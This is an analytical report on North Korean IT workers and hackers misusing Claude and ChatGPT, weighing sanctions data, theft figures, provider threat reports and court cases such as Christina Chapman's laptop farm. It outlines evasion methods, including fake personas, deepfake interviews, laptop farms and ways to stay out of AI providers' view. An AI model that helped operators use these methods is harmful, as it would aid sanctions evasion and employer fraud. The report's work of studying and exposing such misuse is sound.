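# How sanctioned states use commercial AI models for revenue and intrusion

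## Sanctions, North Korea's illicit income, and what an AI provider can see

North Korea is one of the most heavily sanctioned states in the world. The UN Security Council, the United States, the European Union and others restrict its trade, banks and officials because of its nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. Its government still earns foreign currency, partly by placing programmers in remote jobs abroad under false names and partly by stealing cryptocurrency. AI companies have found both kinds of operators using commercial models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, and have made similar discoveries about Russia and Iran, which are also under sanctions. There is good evidence that these operators use AI, but it is much harder to establish how much AI adds to their income, mostly because the people who can see the money are not the ones who can see the conversations with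 the models.

### What the sanctions forbid

By the end of 2017 the UN Security Council had banned North Korea's arms trade and most of its legal exports, including coal, iron ore, seafood and textiles. It had also restricted the wages North Koreans could earn abroad. In Resolution 2375 it barred UN members from giving them work permits without its sanctions committee's approval, and in Resolution 2397 it ordered members to send home, by December 2019, every North Korean earning income on their territory. A separate asset freeze covers the ruling Korean Workers' Party and the state bodies behind the weapons programmes, including the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the foreign intelligence agency that commands the country's most capable hackers. National governments also keep their own sanctions lists. Americans may not do business with a person or company the US Treasury has listed, and must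 freeze any of their property that they hold.

The UN no longer monitors compliance with its sanctions on North Korea. Its Panel of Experts, which used to report twice a year, lost its mandate on 30 April 2024 after a Russian veto, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). That October, eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to replace it. Most official figures now come from this team, a coalition of the United States and friendly states with no Chinese or Russian member. Its footnotes very often cite only information from a participating state, which outsiders cannot check. North Korea's UN mission calls the team illegal and its findings on hacking fabricated, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Briefs U.N. on DPRK Sanctions Evasion*. Private companies independently trace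 stolen cryptocurrency on public ledgers, which provides some outside check on the theft figures, but there is hardly any on the wage figures.

A ban on North Korean labour works only if somebody notices that the worker is North Korean. This is much harder over the internet than on a building site, because a programmer needs little more than a connection and someone else's name. IT work also pays far more. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) puts the average North Korean labourer's pay in Russia at about $7,500 a year. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) estimates that a North Korean IT worker abroad averages about $10,000 a month.

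North Korea turned to cryptocurrency around 2017, as sanctions tightened and its economy worsened. The industry was growing fast, with immature regulation and weak security, and thieves could move coins without going through a bank that would have to enforce the asset freeze. The strategy seems to have worked. The MSMT judges that North Korea probably earned more foreign currency in 2024 than before the expanded sanctions took effect, although weapons sales to Russia account for much of that.

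### How much money each stream brings in

The MSMT worked with Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, and the security company Mandiant to list 31 thefts worth $1.19 billion in 2024 and nine worth $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025. These totals are minimums because the MSMT included only thefts it could attribute to North Korea with high certainty. The 2024 thefts made up about a third of the country's foreign currency revenue that year, which would put total revenue at roughly $3.6 billion. In January 2026 the US State Department added another $400 million, taking the 2025 total past $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

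On 29 October 2026, thieves stole cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. Two days later, the FBI blamed North Korea and put the loss at more than $6 billion (The Korea Times, *FBI says N. Korea responsible for over $6 bil. crypto theft*, 2026). Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) puts the loss at $6.4 billion and calls it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever.

A single theft can account for most of what North Korea steals in a year. TRM Labs, another tracing company, had counted $643 million in North Korean thefts for January to June 2026, as the Thai news site RYT9 reported in *แฮกเกอร์เกาหลีเหนือโกยเงิน 643 ล้านดอลลาร์จากการขโมยคริปโทฯ ครึ่งปีแรก*. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, published after the Binance theft, gives $7.4 billion for 2026. The year before, a single break-in at the exchange Bybit made up $1.46 billion of the $1.65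 billion the MSMT counted. A steep rise in the annual total is therefore weak evidence that the thieves have changed their methods, whether by using AI or otherwise.

North Korea's income from a theft can also be less than the amount stolen. The MSMT found that North Korea had turned all of the Bybit proceeds into cash by September 2025. But issuers and exchanges froze about $2.8 billion of the Binance money within a day or so, according to Chainalysis figures reported in 品傳媒's *北韓駭客占今年加密駭案損失近89%* (2026), a Taiwanese news article. The same article gives Chainalysis's total for suspected North Korean thefts since 2021 as $13.24 billion. That is more than TRM Labs counts since 2017, so the tracing companies disagree about which thefts to include. One attribution can also depend on another. Chainalysis blamed North Korea for the Binance theft partly because the coins had mixed with the proceeds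 of a theft from the exchange Bitget a month earlier, which investigators had already attributed to North Korea. If the Bitget attribution is wrong, the evidence for the Binance one is weaker.

The evidence for wages is thinner. The MSMT estimated that North Korea earned $350 million to $800 million from IT workers in 2024, slightly less than in 2023, and it cites only participating governments for this. It also estimated that 1,000 to 2,000 IT workers were abroad in early 2025 and another 450 to 1,200 were inside North Korea. If each earned $10,000 a month, they would bring in roughly $170 million to $380 million a year, which barely reaches the bottom of the MSMT's revenue range. The MSMT may have undercounted the workers (it calls its headcount conservative), or top earners, some of whom make up to $100,000 a month, may raise the average. The UN Panel's 2023 estimate of 3,000 to 10,000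 IT workers overseas would fit the revenue estimate better.

Later official statements do not narrow this down. When the US Treasury sanctioned ten people and one entity over the scheme on 28 October 2026, it cited "hundreds of millions of dollars" (statement reproduced in Newsroom America, *Treasury Sanctions 10 People and One Entity*, 2026). The MSMT's 2026 estimate of $450 million to $800 million is for 2025 and covers all North Korean labourers abroad, including seamstresses and drone builders. It should not be added to the IT-worker figure, because some people may be counted in both.

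The two streams also overlap. IT workers committed nine of the 31 thefts on the MSMT's list for 2024. These thefts were usually small and together brought in about $23 million, under 2 percent of the total. Specialised hacking groups carried out the big thefts.

### How the IT-worker scheme runs

The scheme has five steps: identity, application, interview, work and payment. A team of at least eight members that operated from an apartment complex in Vientiane, Laos, illustrates most of them. The MSMT traced the team to Chonsurim Trading Corporation, a front company of North Korea's defence ministry.

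A worker first needs another identity. Some personas are invented, some are stolen, and many mix real and false details. The Vientiane team got the credentials of real Ukrainians from facilitators, people outside North Korea who lend or procure identities, host equipment or move money for the scheme. The worker then applies for jobs directly, through recruiters or on freelance platforms. The Vientiane team built its CVs from freelance projects it had completed. In late 2024, Mandiant observed another worker who ran at least twelve personas across Europe and the United States and used some as references for others.

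At the interview, a live person has to match the paperwork. Microsoft described workers using voice-changing software to hide their accents in a March 2026 post on its security blog. After the hire, the employer often sends a company laptop to the worker's supposed home, where a facilitator receives it and keeps it running so that the worker can connect from abroad. A house or office full of these laptops is called a laptop farm. The Vientiane team used a variant of this setup, with computers that facilitators kept in Ukraine.

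Much of the work is real. One member of the team, posing as a Ukrainian, probably earned more than €200,000 in a year from a European manufacturer, and the team's developers worked for one American software company for eight years. In 2022 a member rose to a senior position at an American start-up and hired other North Koreans as subcontractors. Many of these jobs began before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, which makes it hard to credit AI with the scheme's success. Competent work also gives employers no cause for suspicion. Since late 2024, however, Mandiant has seen more workers threaten to release company data after being fired.

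Payment goes through accounts in other people's names or through cryptocurrency, then through brokers who convert it and pass it on. Each team has a manager who finds the identity documents and payment accounts and enforces a quota, generally at least $10,000 per worker per month. The worker may keep as little as 5 to 10 percent. Greig (2026) reports in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* that the Treasury's October 2026 list includes one such manager in Russia and two Russians accused of laundering the earnings. Facilitators are the part of the scheme that foreign police can reach. After the MSMT named some of them, Argentina opened an investigation and Pakistan opened a legal case, according to Greig (2026) in *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report*.

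### One group, several names

Each security company names the activity it sees in its own data, so the same hackers can have four or five names. Two names match well when they cover the same people and tools, and only partly when one covers more than the other. The table follows the MSMT's matches and adds Microsoft's names for the IT workers.

| Common name | Names used elsewhere | Match |
|---|---|---|
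| TraderTraitor | Microsoft: Jade Sleet; Google: UNC4899 | Same group |
| CryptoCore | Microsoft: Sapphire Sleet; Palo Alto Networks: Alluring Pisces | Same group |
| Citrine Sleet | Palo Alto Networks: Gleaming Pisces; also AppleJeus | Same group |
| Kimsuky | Google: APT43 | Same group |
| Andariel | Microsoft: Onyx Sleet; Google: APT45; CrowdStrike: Silent Chollima | Same group |
| APT38 | Also Bluenoroff | Partial: an older label for what analysts now split into TraderTraitor and CryptoCore |
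| Lazarus Group | Many companies and newspapers | Partial: four groups in the MSMT's usage, almost any North Korean hacker in other people's |
| IT workers | Microsoft: Jasper Sleet, Coral Sleet; also Wagemole | Partial: clusters of activity, not the whole workforce |
| Contagious Interview | Cisco: Famous Chollima | Partial: a campaign of fake job interviews on one side, a group on the other |

The name "Lazarus" causes the most confusion. A newspaper that blames Lazarus for a theft may mean a particular team inside the Reconnaissance General Bureau, or only that North Korea did it.

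### What a provider can see

An AI provider has an account's sign-up data, such as an email address and perhaps a phone number. It also has the user's internet address, device and hours of use, and a payment record if the account is paid. Finally, it has the conversations, including what the user typed or pasted in and what the model wrote back.

None of this identifies a North Korean very well by itself. IT workers who hold jobs under borrowed names also use them to sign up for accounts, and a disguised connection can make them appear to be in almost any country. In their conversations with the model, they mostly ask for what other programmers ask for. Microsoft gives the example of a request for help answering an email. Thousands of honest employees make the same request every day with a different intent.

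A provider usually confirms that an account is linked to North Korea through evidence from outside the conversation, such as an email or internet address that an investigator has already tied to the country. Anthropic found the IT workers described in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) this way. Public reporting led it to a first set of accounts, and private exchanges with other companies led it to more.

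An AI provider sees only the conversation, so it does not know who the employer is unless the user mentions it. It cannot tell whether a job application its model helped polish got anyone hired, what the job paid, or whether a message the model translated reached a victim. The employer, the payment company and the tracing company each have part of this information, but they normally cannot see the conversations.

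A provider cannot see what its users do with a competitor's model. According to the MSMT, both CryptoCore and TraderTraitor have obtained ChatGPT accounts, and in 2025 TraderTraitor also acquired accounts with the Chinese provider DeepSeek, which OpenAI cannot see. If a user downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own machine, there may be no provider watching at all. So when a banned account's owner disappears, the provider cannot easily tell whether it has stopped an operation or only lost sight of it. The FBI attributes the $6 billion Binance theft to TraderTraitor, but the group's accounts with at least two AI providers do not establish that it used a model in the theft.

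### Why threat reports are not counts

Most of what the public knows about this misuse comes from threat reports, in which a provider or security company describes cases that it found and acted on. A case appears in a report only if the operator used that company's product and the company noticed the misuse and decided to publish it. Anthropic described its 2025 cases only as "several recent examples", and Microsoft warned that its examples do not cover every technique or actor.

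The published cases are probably a biased sample. If a provider finds accounts by following other people's leads, it will find groups that others already know about, and it will tend to catch the careless before the careful. Providers are also more likely to publish striking cases than dull ones, though dull use, such as fixing code or answering colleagues, may be most of what happens. This makes comparisons between companies unreliable. A provider with ten published cases may have more misuse than a provider with two, or it may just have better investigators and a more open publication policy. Anthropic thought that its cases "likely reflect consistent patterns" across all the leading models, which is a reasonable guess, but it can't confirm this from its own accounts.

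Reported trends have the same problem. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) describes North Korean groups expanding their use of AI "with varying levels of adoption". Microsoft monitors many devices and email accounts, so its assessment deserves weight. But a company that looks harder for AI use each year will find more of it, even if the use stays flat.

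Microsoft says it has disrupted thousands of accounts associated with fraudulent IT work. A single worker with a dozen personas could be behind many of them, so the count doesn't show how many people were involved.

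## IT workers who used Claude and ChatGPT to get and keep jobs

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described three cases of suspected North Korean IT workers using their services. In all three, the workers used a model to invent job applicants, apply for remote jobs and answer interview questions. In Anthropic's case and the first of OpenAI's two, they also used it to do the work once hired. Anthropic claimed that the workers it found could not have held their jobs without AI. If so, North Korea no longer needs trained programmers for the scheme and could put far more people into it. Otherwise, AI has mostly saved time for people who could already do the work.

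### What the workers did with Claude

Anthropic published its case in August 2025. The company described "a large number of accounts" but did not give a figure or say how many people used them, for how long, or for which employers. It followed leads first from public reporting and then from other companies, so the sample includes only people outsiders had already noticed and people connected to them.

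The workers first built personas, using Claude to write professional backgrounds, project histories, portfolios and coherent career stories. They also asked about things that a real person with that background would know. In one of Anthropic's illustrations, a user building an Australian persona asks which country a Sydney university is in.

They then tailored CVs to job descriptions, wrote cover letters and rehearsed interview answers. Some also got help from Claude during employers' coding tests. One illustration involves a client who wants blockchain developers. Such jobs carry an extra risk for the employer because IT workers have also stolen cryptocurrency, but Anthropic reports no theft in this case.

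Once hired, the workers used Claude to write code, respond to colleagues' comments on it and keep up with office messages. Anthropic calls the scheme's last phase "revenue generation", but it has no evidence of its own about the money. It gives no salary for any worker it found and cites the FBI's estimate that the whole scheme earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

### What the percentages measure

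Anthropic classified 61 percent of the workers' activity as frontend development, which means building the parts of a website or app that users see. Another 26 percent was scripting and general programming, 10 percent was interview preparation, and 3 percent was backend development, the work on servers behind the site. Anthropic found that about 80 percent of the use was consistent with active employment.

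These are the only usage figures in any of the three cases. They are hard to interpret because Anthropic does not say whether it counted conversations, messages, accounts or something else. The unit matters because a single afternoon of debugging could count as one conversation or a hundred messages.

The four categories add up to 100 percent, but none of them covers CVs, personas, emails or chats with colleagues, all of which Anthropic describes at length. Anthropic either counted those requests under other headings or left them out of the table, so we can't tell from the figures how much the workers relied on Claude for their English. The evidence for that reliance comes entirely from Anthropic's descriptions and examples.

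Anthropic connected 80 percent of the activity to a current job, but programming of all kinds makes up 90 percent of the table. If both figures have the same base, at least a tenth of the activity was programming that Anthropic did not connect to a current job. Coding tests, portfolio projects and practice could explain this.

A worker might spend a month looking for a job and then a year doing it, so daily work would make up most of the recorded use even if Claude made its biggest difference in a one-hour interview. The figure therefore doesn't show that AI mattered more for doing the job than for getting it.

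The 61 percent could mean that weak programmers were sticking to easier work, or it could just reflect which jobs were available or which tasks Claude was good at. A worker who knew backend development well would also need less help with it, and so would have fewer conversations about it. A comparison with ordinary professional programmers on Claude would help distinguish these explanations, but Anthropic does not provide one.

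### OpenAI's two cases

OpenAI had described similar activity twice before. The first report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025), covers dozens of banned accounts whose users wrote CVs, online profiles and cover letters for fictitious applicants, often for a specific job listing. They then created more fictitious people to give those applicants references and recommend them for openings.

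The same users wrote social media posts to recruit real people as facilitators. OpenAI found some of the users' content on LinkedIn. This is one of the few points in the three cases where a provider could trace its model's output outside its own service. The finding does not show that anyone replied to a post or hired an applicant.

The personas also seem to have used ChatGPT to answer technical and behavioural questions in interviews, although OpenAI did not see them use its speech-to-speech tools. Once apparently hired, they asked it for help with code, troubleshooting and messages to coworkers. They also asked for excuses for avoiding video calls, working odd hours and logging in from countries where they were not supposed to be.

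Requests for excuses are stronger evidence of a link to North Korea than requests for coding help, because almost any programmer might ask for help with a bug, but far fewer need a cover story for where they are. They still aren't proof, since some honest employees need one too, such as people who quietly work from abroad.

According to the June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, users had moved from writing personas by hand to generating CVs in bulk, with scripts that matched each CV to a job description and kept its work history consistent. OpenAI divides the operators into core operators and contractors.

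The core operators ran CV production and looked into software for tracking job applications. They wrote what looked like job advertisements for contractors, and text to recruit Americans to receive company laptops. They also researched how to use those laptops remotely and how to get past identity checks on live video. OpenAI saw them research these methods, but that does not mean they succeeded.

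The contractors seem to have had a narrower role. They used ChatGPT to complete applications and write what appeared to be messages to the core operators about their pay and the personas they were using. OpenAI saw signs that some operators were in Africa and posed as applicants, and it thought some contractors may have operated hardware inside the United States. OpenAI gives no number for either group.

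If the scheme pays outsiders to apply for jobs, the person using the model may be neither North Korean nor a programmer, contrary to the usual picture of an IT worker as a North Korean programmer with a false name. The account may still be part of the scheme, but its conversations would then be weak evidence of the skills of the person who does the work after the hire.

### How sure the companies are that these were North Koreans

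In both of its cases, OpenAI said it could not determine the users' locations or nationalities. It connected them to North Korea because their behaviour matched what Microsoft, Google and others had published about the IT-worker scheme. This is fairly weak evidence on its own, because people in other countries also fake identities to get remote jobs, and many of them would need the same kinds of CVs, references and borrowed laptops.

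Anthropic is much less cautious and calls the users "North Korean operatives". It has a better basis for this, since it started from leads that other investigators had already connected to the scheme, but its attribution can only be as reliable as theirs. Anthropic does not publish the technical traces in this case or state how confident it is, so outsiders cannot check the link.

OpenAI mostly describes people creating applicants, while Anthropic's figures are mostly about programming. The workers may have preferred ChatGPT for writing and Claude for code, but the difference may also come from how each company found its accounts. Somebody who writes references for people who don't exist is much easier to spot than somebody who pastes in broken code. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts requests such as translating text and modifying code in a "gray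 zone", because they could be innocent or abusive depending on the context.

OpenAI does not say how it first found the accounts. If it relied mainly on suspicious requests, it would have found mostly activity from the hiring stage. Anthropic followed outside leads, so it could find a worker's account even if the worker used it only for programming. This possible difference is a good reason not to treat the two companies' cases as a survey of which model the workers use for which tasks.

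### Could the workers do the job without AI?

Anthropic argues that the workers' technical competence is "simulated rather than possessed". Its reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The workers ask Claude for help with basic technical tasks and ordinary workplace messages.
2. They therefore cannot write code or communicate professionally by themselves.
3. They nevertheless pass interviews, hold engineering jobs and satisfy their employers.
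4. Claude must therefore be supplying the competence they lack.
5. North Korea used to train its IT workers for years at places such as Kim Il Sung University and Kim Chaek University of Technology, which limited how many it could deploy. AI has removed that limit.

The conversations that Anthropic publishes are simulations, which its investigators wrote to illustrate what they had seen. There are good reasons not to publish users' real conversations, but readers then have to trust the investigators' judgment of what was typical.

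The simulated examples also mix up different kinds of ignorance. One user asks how to use Outlook, and another asks how to check whether a programming language is installed. These would be surprising gaps in a professional engineer's knowledge. Another asks how to set up Kafka, a system for passing data between programs, on a cluster of servers, which many experienced engineers would look up. Another does not understand an emoticon and a colleague's message about a picnic. That user may well struggle with American office life but could be an excellent programmer.

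The inference that workers who ask for help can't work without it is even weaker. A provider sees what users ask for, but not what they do by themselves or could have done without the model. By 2025 many competent programmers were asking AI for code they could have written, because it was faster. An IT worker with a quota of at least $10,000 a month has a stronger reason than most to do the same.

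A user's conversations with the model can show whether they lack skill or are only in a hurry. A skilled programmer will often notice the model's mistakes, reject a bad design or arrive with a diagnosis of the bug, while a weak one will paste in the error message and accept whatever comes back. Anthropic had the conversations and may have checked them for these signs, but it reports no such comparison and does not say what share of the accounts showed the basic gaps.

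Anthropic's report also varies in how strongly it describes the workers' dependence on AI. In places they only "appear unable" to perform basic tasks, while elsewhere their dependency is "complete" and they "cannot" build simple components without step-by-step guidance. The report uses nearly the same language for a British ransomware seller, whose dependency on AI is also "seemingly complete". Both cases support its broader thesis that AI lowers the barriers to sophisticated crime. That thesis may well be right, but the repeated wording makes the finding about IT workers look more like an interpretation than a measurement.

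The argument also holds only if the same people were both incompetent and successful. If the user who couldn't use Outlook never got a job, or lost it after three weeks, then Claude did not supply enough competence to matter.

Anthropic has little direct evidence that the workers held jobs at Fortune 500 companies. Its full report attributes the claim to "public reporting", but its shorter web summary presents it as Anthropic's own discovery. The public reporting was often imprecise. For instance, Axios' *OpenAI blocks ChatGPT accounts linked to North Korean IT worker fraud* (2025) describes the schemes as "plaguing nearly every Fortune 500 company", which could include companies that received a fake application and rejected it.

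The 80 percent figure suggests that many users had some kind of job, since people rarely respond to code reviews outside of work, but it doesn't show that their employers were satisfied. OpenAI is more careful on this point and says it cannot independently assess whether the operations it found succeeded.

Anthropic's sample may also have included hired applicants, like the contractors OpenAI described. If so, some of the naive questions may have come from people whom nobody expected to do the engineering. Several people could also have shared an account, which might make a beginner and a competent programmer look like one confused person. Anthropic does not discuss either possibility.

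### Has AI removed the training bottleneck?

Anthropic's most ambitious claim is about North Korea's whole workforce. Anthropic writes in the full report that Claude and other models have "effectively removed" the limit that training used to impose, and in the web summary that AI has "eliminated" it.

The summary also acknowledges that the scheme began before large language models were in use. The North Korean team in Laos described earlier worked for one American software company for eight years, so at least some of these workers could do the job without AI. The claim must therefore be about newer workers who would not have been good enough to deploy without AI.

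Official estimates don't clearly show the rise in workers or earnings that would be expected if AI had let North Korea deploy many such people. The sanctions monitoring team thought that IT workers earned slightly less in 2024 than in 2023, and its estimate of the number abroad in early 2025 was well below the UN Panel's estimate for 2023. These estimates are poor, and the two bodies may have counted differently. It may also have been too early to see much effect in 2024, since a new worker would need time to build a persona and find a job. The estimates are therefore only mild evidence against Anthropic's claim.

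The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026) describes workers moving into new occupations. This could be because AI lets them do jobs they had not trained for, or because technology companies have become better at spotting fake applicants and the workers have gone looking for easier employers.

AI probably helps passable programmers who write poor English and lets good programmers hold more than one job. *How AI services power the DPRK’s IT contracting scams* (2025), from Okta, a company that sells login and identity software, describes workers who used AI services to translate, transcribe and summarise messages and to manage several personas' communications in one place. Okta also found that AI tools helped them keep several jobs at once.

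Anthropic also thinks that each operator can now probably hold several jobs that would have been impossible to combine without AI. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the operators can't do basic technical work, because someone who needs step-by-step help with a simple web component would have struggled to satisfy three employers with the models of 2025. The two claims are more plausible if they describe different workers, some who need AI to do a job at all and others who use it to take on more jobs.

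Anthropic's stronger claim has probably become more plausible since it was made, because models can now do much more of an engineer's work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one user, likely an independent consultant, who relied on Claude for most of the engineering on a national phone-surveillance platform in Mali. That user may have been a capable engineer, so the case does not show that a novice could have done it. But if one person can now direct Claude to build a system that size, a weak programmer might be able to use it to keep an ordinary frontend job. Even if Anthropic overstated what AI did for the workers of 2025, it may be right about later ones.

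### Would skilled workers appear in the sample?

Skilled workers would probably be underrepresented in the conversations, partly because weak programmers ask more questions. In a hypothetical group of 100 workers who use Claude, 20 are weak programmers who each start 50 conversations a week, and 80 are good programmers who each start five. The weak programmers would produce 1,000 of the 1,400 weekly conversations, or about 71 percent. An investigator who read a random sample of the conversations would conclude that most of the workers were weak programmers.

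Counting accounts instead of conversations would fix this problem, but following other people's leads would still bias the results towards careless workers. The careful workers may well be more experienced.

Some skilled workers may also use AI through an employer's account, since many companies pay for coding assistants and expect their programmers to use them. A North Korean using such an account looks to the AI provider like any other employee of a legitimate American customer. The most successful workers, who hold good jobs at companies that pay for these tools, could therefore be the hardest for a provider to detect.

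Anthropic does not describe any skilled workers, though its sample probably included some, since good programmers also use Claude and not all of them are careful. If it found none, that would be real evidence that the workforce had changed. But it may have found some and left them out because competent questions don't make much of a case study. A count of how many accounts showed basic gaps in skill and how many did not would largely settle this.

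Anthropic's ban was also a natural test of whether the workers could do their jobs without AI, because they all lost access to Claude at about the same time. If they could not, some employers should have noticed their work slow down or get much worse. The test is imperfect because a banned worker could open a new account or switch to ChatGPT within minutes. Neither company has published anything about what happened to the workers' output, which only an employer could observe. Employers and prosecutors have their own evidence about what these workers could do.

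In its 2026 report, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it. The IT-worker case has a fair amount of evidence about what the workers did with AI, but little about how they would have done without it beyond the investigators' impression that they could not have coped.

### What the companies did afterwards

Anthropic banned the accounts and improved its tools for collecting known indicators, storing them, and matching them against activity on its platform. These indicators are technical traces that investigators have already tied to an actor. According to the web summary, Anthropic also shared its findings with the authorities.

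For an extortion case in the same report, Anthropic began developing a classifier, an automated tool that screens for a particular kind of misuse. Anthropic mentions no classifier for the IT workers. This makes sense, because their requests mostly look like ordinary IT work and so are harder to screen for than an extortionist's, which are often recognizable as extortion.

OpenAI also banned the accounts it found and shared its findings with other companies and the authorities. In June it added that using AI at every step had probably made the workers more efficient but had also exposed them, since its investigators could follow the whole process and warn the relevant companies about each stage. This disadvantage applies only to workers whom a provider notices.

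The bans removed dozens of accounts but do not seem to have ended the activity. About four months after the February case, OpenAI described new campaigns of the same type on ChatGPT, now with automated CVs and hired contractors. OpenAI writes about "these actors" as if the earlier group had come back, but does not establish that they were the same people.

Neither company reports warning a specific employer, and often it would not have known whom to warn. A banned worker might therefore have kept working with the help of another model.

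Both companies have since published threat reports that contain little about IT workers. Anthropic's 2026 report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and its sections on cyber operations and scams contain no North Korean IT-worker case. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) is about two groups of accounts that probably came from China.

The workers appear to have kept using these models. Microsoft was still describing their use of AI in March 2026, and in October the US Justice Department announced a crackdown on IT-worker schemes that had affected more than 70 American companies, according to The Korea Herald's *US clamps down on N. Korean IT worker schemes* (2026). Anthropic chose its 2026 cases because they were the most notable and novel, and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". A North Korean worker asking for help with a web page was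 no longer novel by then, so Anthropic could have banned many more such workers without writing about it.

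## What prosecutors, employers and infiltrators saw of the IT-worker scheme

Police, employers and a few researchers who infiltrated North Korean teams have seen things that an AI provider can't, such as who turned up for the interview and who did the work afterwards. They often describe teams in which one person gets the job and another does it. They also often mention AI, but nearly always at the hiring stage. Anthropic suggested that the typical worker is unskilled and gets their technical work from Claude. These accounts make that less likely, but none of these observers has published a close enough look at the work itself to rule it out for some workers.

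### What governments have said about AI

In May 2024, the FBI already listed help with buying AI models among the services that Americans provided to North Korean IT workers. The FBI (2025) repeated the line word for word in July 2025, so the later notice isn't evidence of a new discovery. The FBI doesn't explain there what the workers wanted the models for. The help matters to AI providers because an account that a real American pays for will look like an American's account.

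Later warnings are mostly about disguise. In January 2025 the FBI reported in *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* that workers had used AI and face-swapping software in video interviews to hide who they were. Okta also knew of recorded interviews in which people it strongly suspected of working for North Korea used live deepfake video. That August the United States, Japan and South Korea named "leveraging AI tools" as one way the workers hide their identities and locations (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on North Korean Information Technology Workers*).

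Eleven governments gave more detail in a joint alert on 31 July 2026, which the German Federal Foreign Office released in Germany as *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026). They wrote that the workers were using AI to obscure their identities and expand their activities around the world. They told employers to watch for video that looks artificially generated and profiles that read like bad machine translation. But they added that a large language model could write a convincing profile in a second language, which makes clumsy English a less useful warning sign than it was.

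In these 2025 notices and the 2026 alert, no government claims that AI does the technical work. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because the governments were writing to help employers spot false applicants. AI-written code doesn't help employers do that, since so many honest programmers use AI too.

The eleven governments also wrote that the workers "often possess high-level skills", and that some may trade foreign exchange fraudulently with automated systems they built themselves. This contradicts Anthropic's description of people who can't do basic technical tasks. However, eleven governments signing the same statement doesn't mean that each observed this independently. Governments also reuse old wording in these warnings, as the FBI did with its line about AI models, so the phrase may describe the workforce of a few years ago.

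The newest guidance, the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (13 October 2026), focuses more on human help. It reports that dozens of North Korean teams were hiring Americans and others for a wider range of tasks, including appearing on camera, attending interviews and taking drug tests. Some teams got a job at a Western company and then paid a freelancer, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or a neighbouring country, a fraction of the salary to do it. Others paid freelancers to apply by hand for as many jobs as possible. OpenAI had seen operators generate CVs in bulk with scripts, so the teams seem to be using both software and cheap labour to apply for more jobs.

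The FBI thinks the teams do this to avoid detection, get around arrests and hold more jobs at once. It bases this view on several years of its own investigations, which outsiders mostly can't check. It also warned employers that aggressive controls are unusually likely to produce false positives, because much of what these workers do looks like ordinary remote work.

### Christina Chapman's laptop farm

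Court cases provide firmer evidence about jobs and money. Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm in her Arizona home. She pleaded guilty in February 2025 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy to launder money. In July a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison. The main figures come from the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025):

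| | |
|---|---|
| Employers deceived | 309 US companies and two international ones |
| Stolen American identities | 68 |
| Money earned | More than $17 million |
| Laptops seized from the house in October 2023 | More than 90 |
| Laptops and other devices sent abroad | 49 |
| Forfeited money that was due to the North Koreans | $284,555.92 |
| Further judgment against Chapman | $176,850 |

The employers included a major television network, an aerospace manufacturer and an American carmaker. The workers also tried to get jobs at two US government agencies, mostly without success. Chapman received their wages in her own bank accounts, forged payroll cheques in the stolen names and sent the money overseas. She was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison. The $176,850 judgment against her equals what she had charged the workers for her help, according to Fortune (2025), and is about 1 percent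 of what the scheme made.

The scheme earned about $55,000 per company and $250,000 per stolen identity, so workers used each identity to get jobs at four or five companies on average. Some of these jobs must have followed one another, but the 90 laptops suggest that many ran at the same time. Agents searched the house less than a year after ChatGPT came out, and prosecutors described the scheme as years long, so the workers probably got many of these jobs without a chatbot. The Chapman case shows that a team could hold a great many jobs before AI was much help. It doesn't refute Anthropic's view that AI lets each operator hold more jobs, because the number of people behind the 68 identities is unknown.

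Chapman's guilty plea makes the case strong evidence about the laptops, identities and wages, but much weaker evidence about the workers' abilities. The IRS, citing court documents, calls North Korea's IT workers "highly skilled", but prosecutors did not need to prove that to convict Chapman. The IRS doesn't mention AI, but this is little evidence that the workers didn't use it, because prosecutors did not need to prove AI use either.

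Chapman's was one of the largest such schemes the Justice Department had charged. In a January 2025 indictment, prosecutors also accused two Americans of running a laptop farm in North Carolina for workers who had got jobs at 64 organisations, according to Okta. By the time Chapman was sentenced, US authorities had disrupted 29 laptop farms and were offering rewards of up to $15 million for help in catching North Koreans involved in these and other schemes, SecurityWeek reported. The FBI has since seen the teams use more farms with fewer laptops in each, so that they lose less in a single raid.

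The scheme also operates outside the United States. In September 2026 New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre described its first public case, according to News Wire's *North Korean worker used fake ID to get remote IT job* (2026). A contractor at a large business had recruited a New Zealander to receive and operate the company's laptop. The business became suspicious of the contractor's identity details, went to the authorities, ended the contract and refused to pay. The contractor then threatened to leak commercially sensitive information.

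The US Treasury sanctions the scheme's managers and money handlers. In March 2026 it listed six people and two entities (*Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*). In other rounds it listed the Korea Sobaeksu Trading Company and three associates (*Treasury Sanctions Clandestine IT Worker Network Funding the DPRK’s Weapons Programs*), and eight people and two entities involved in laundering (*Treasury Sanctions DPRK Bankers and Institutions Involved in Laundering Cybercrime Proceeds*). The Treasury can list somebody without a trial, so these accusations carry less weight than a conviction.

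### A cell that applied for 166,893 jobs

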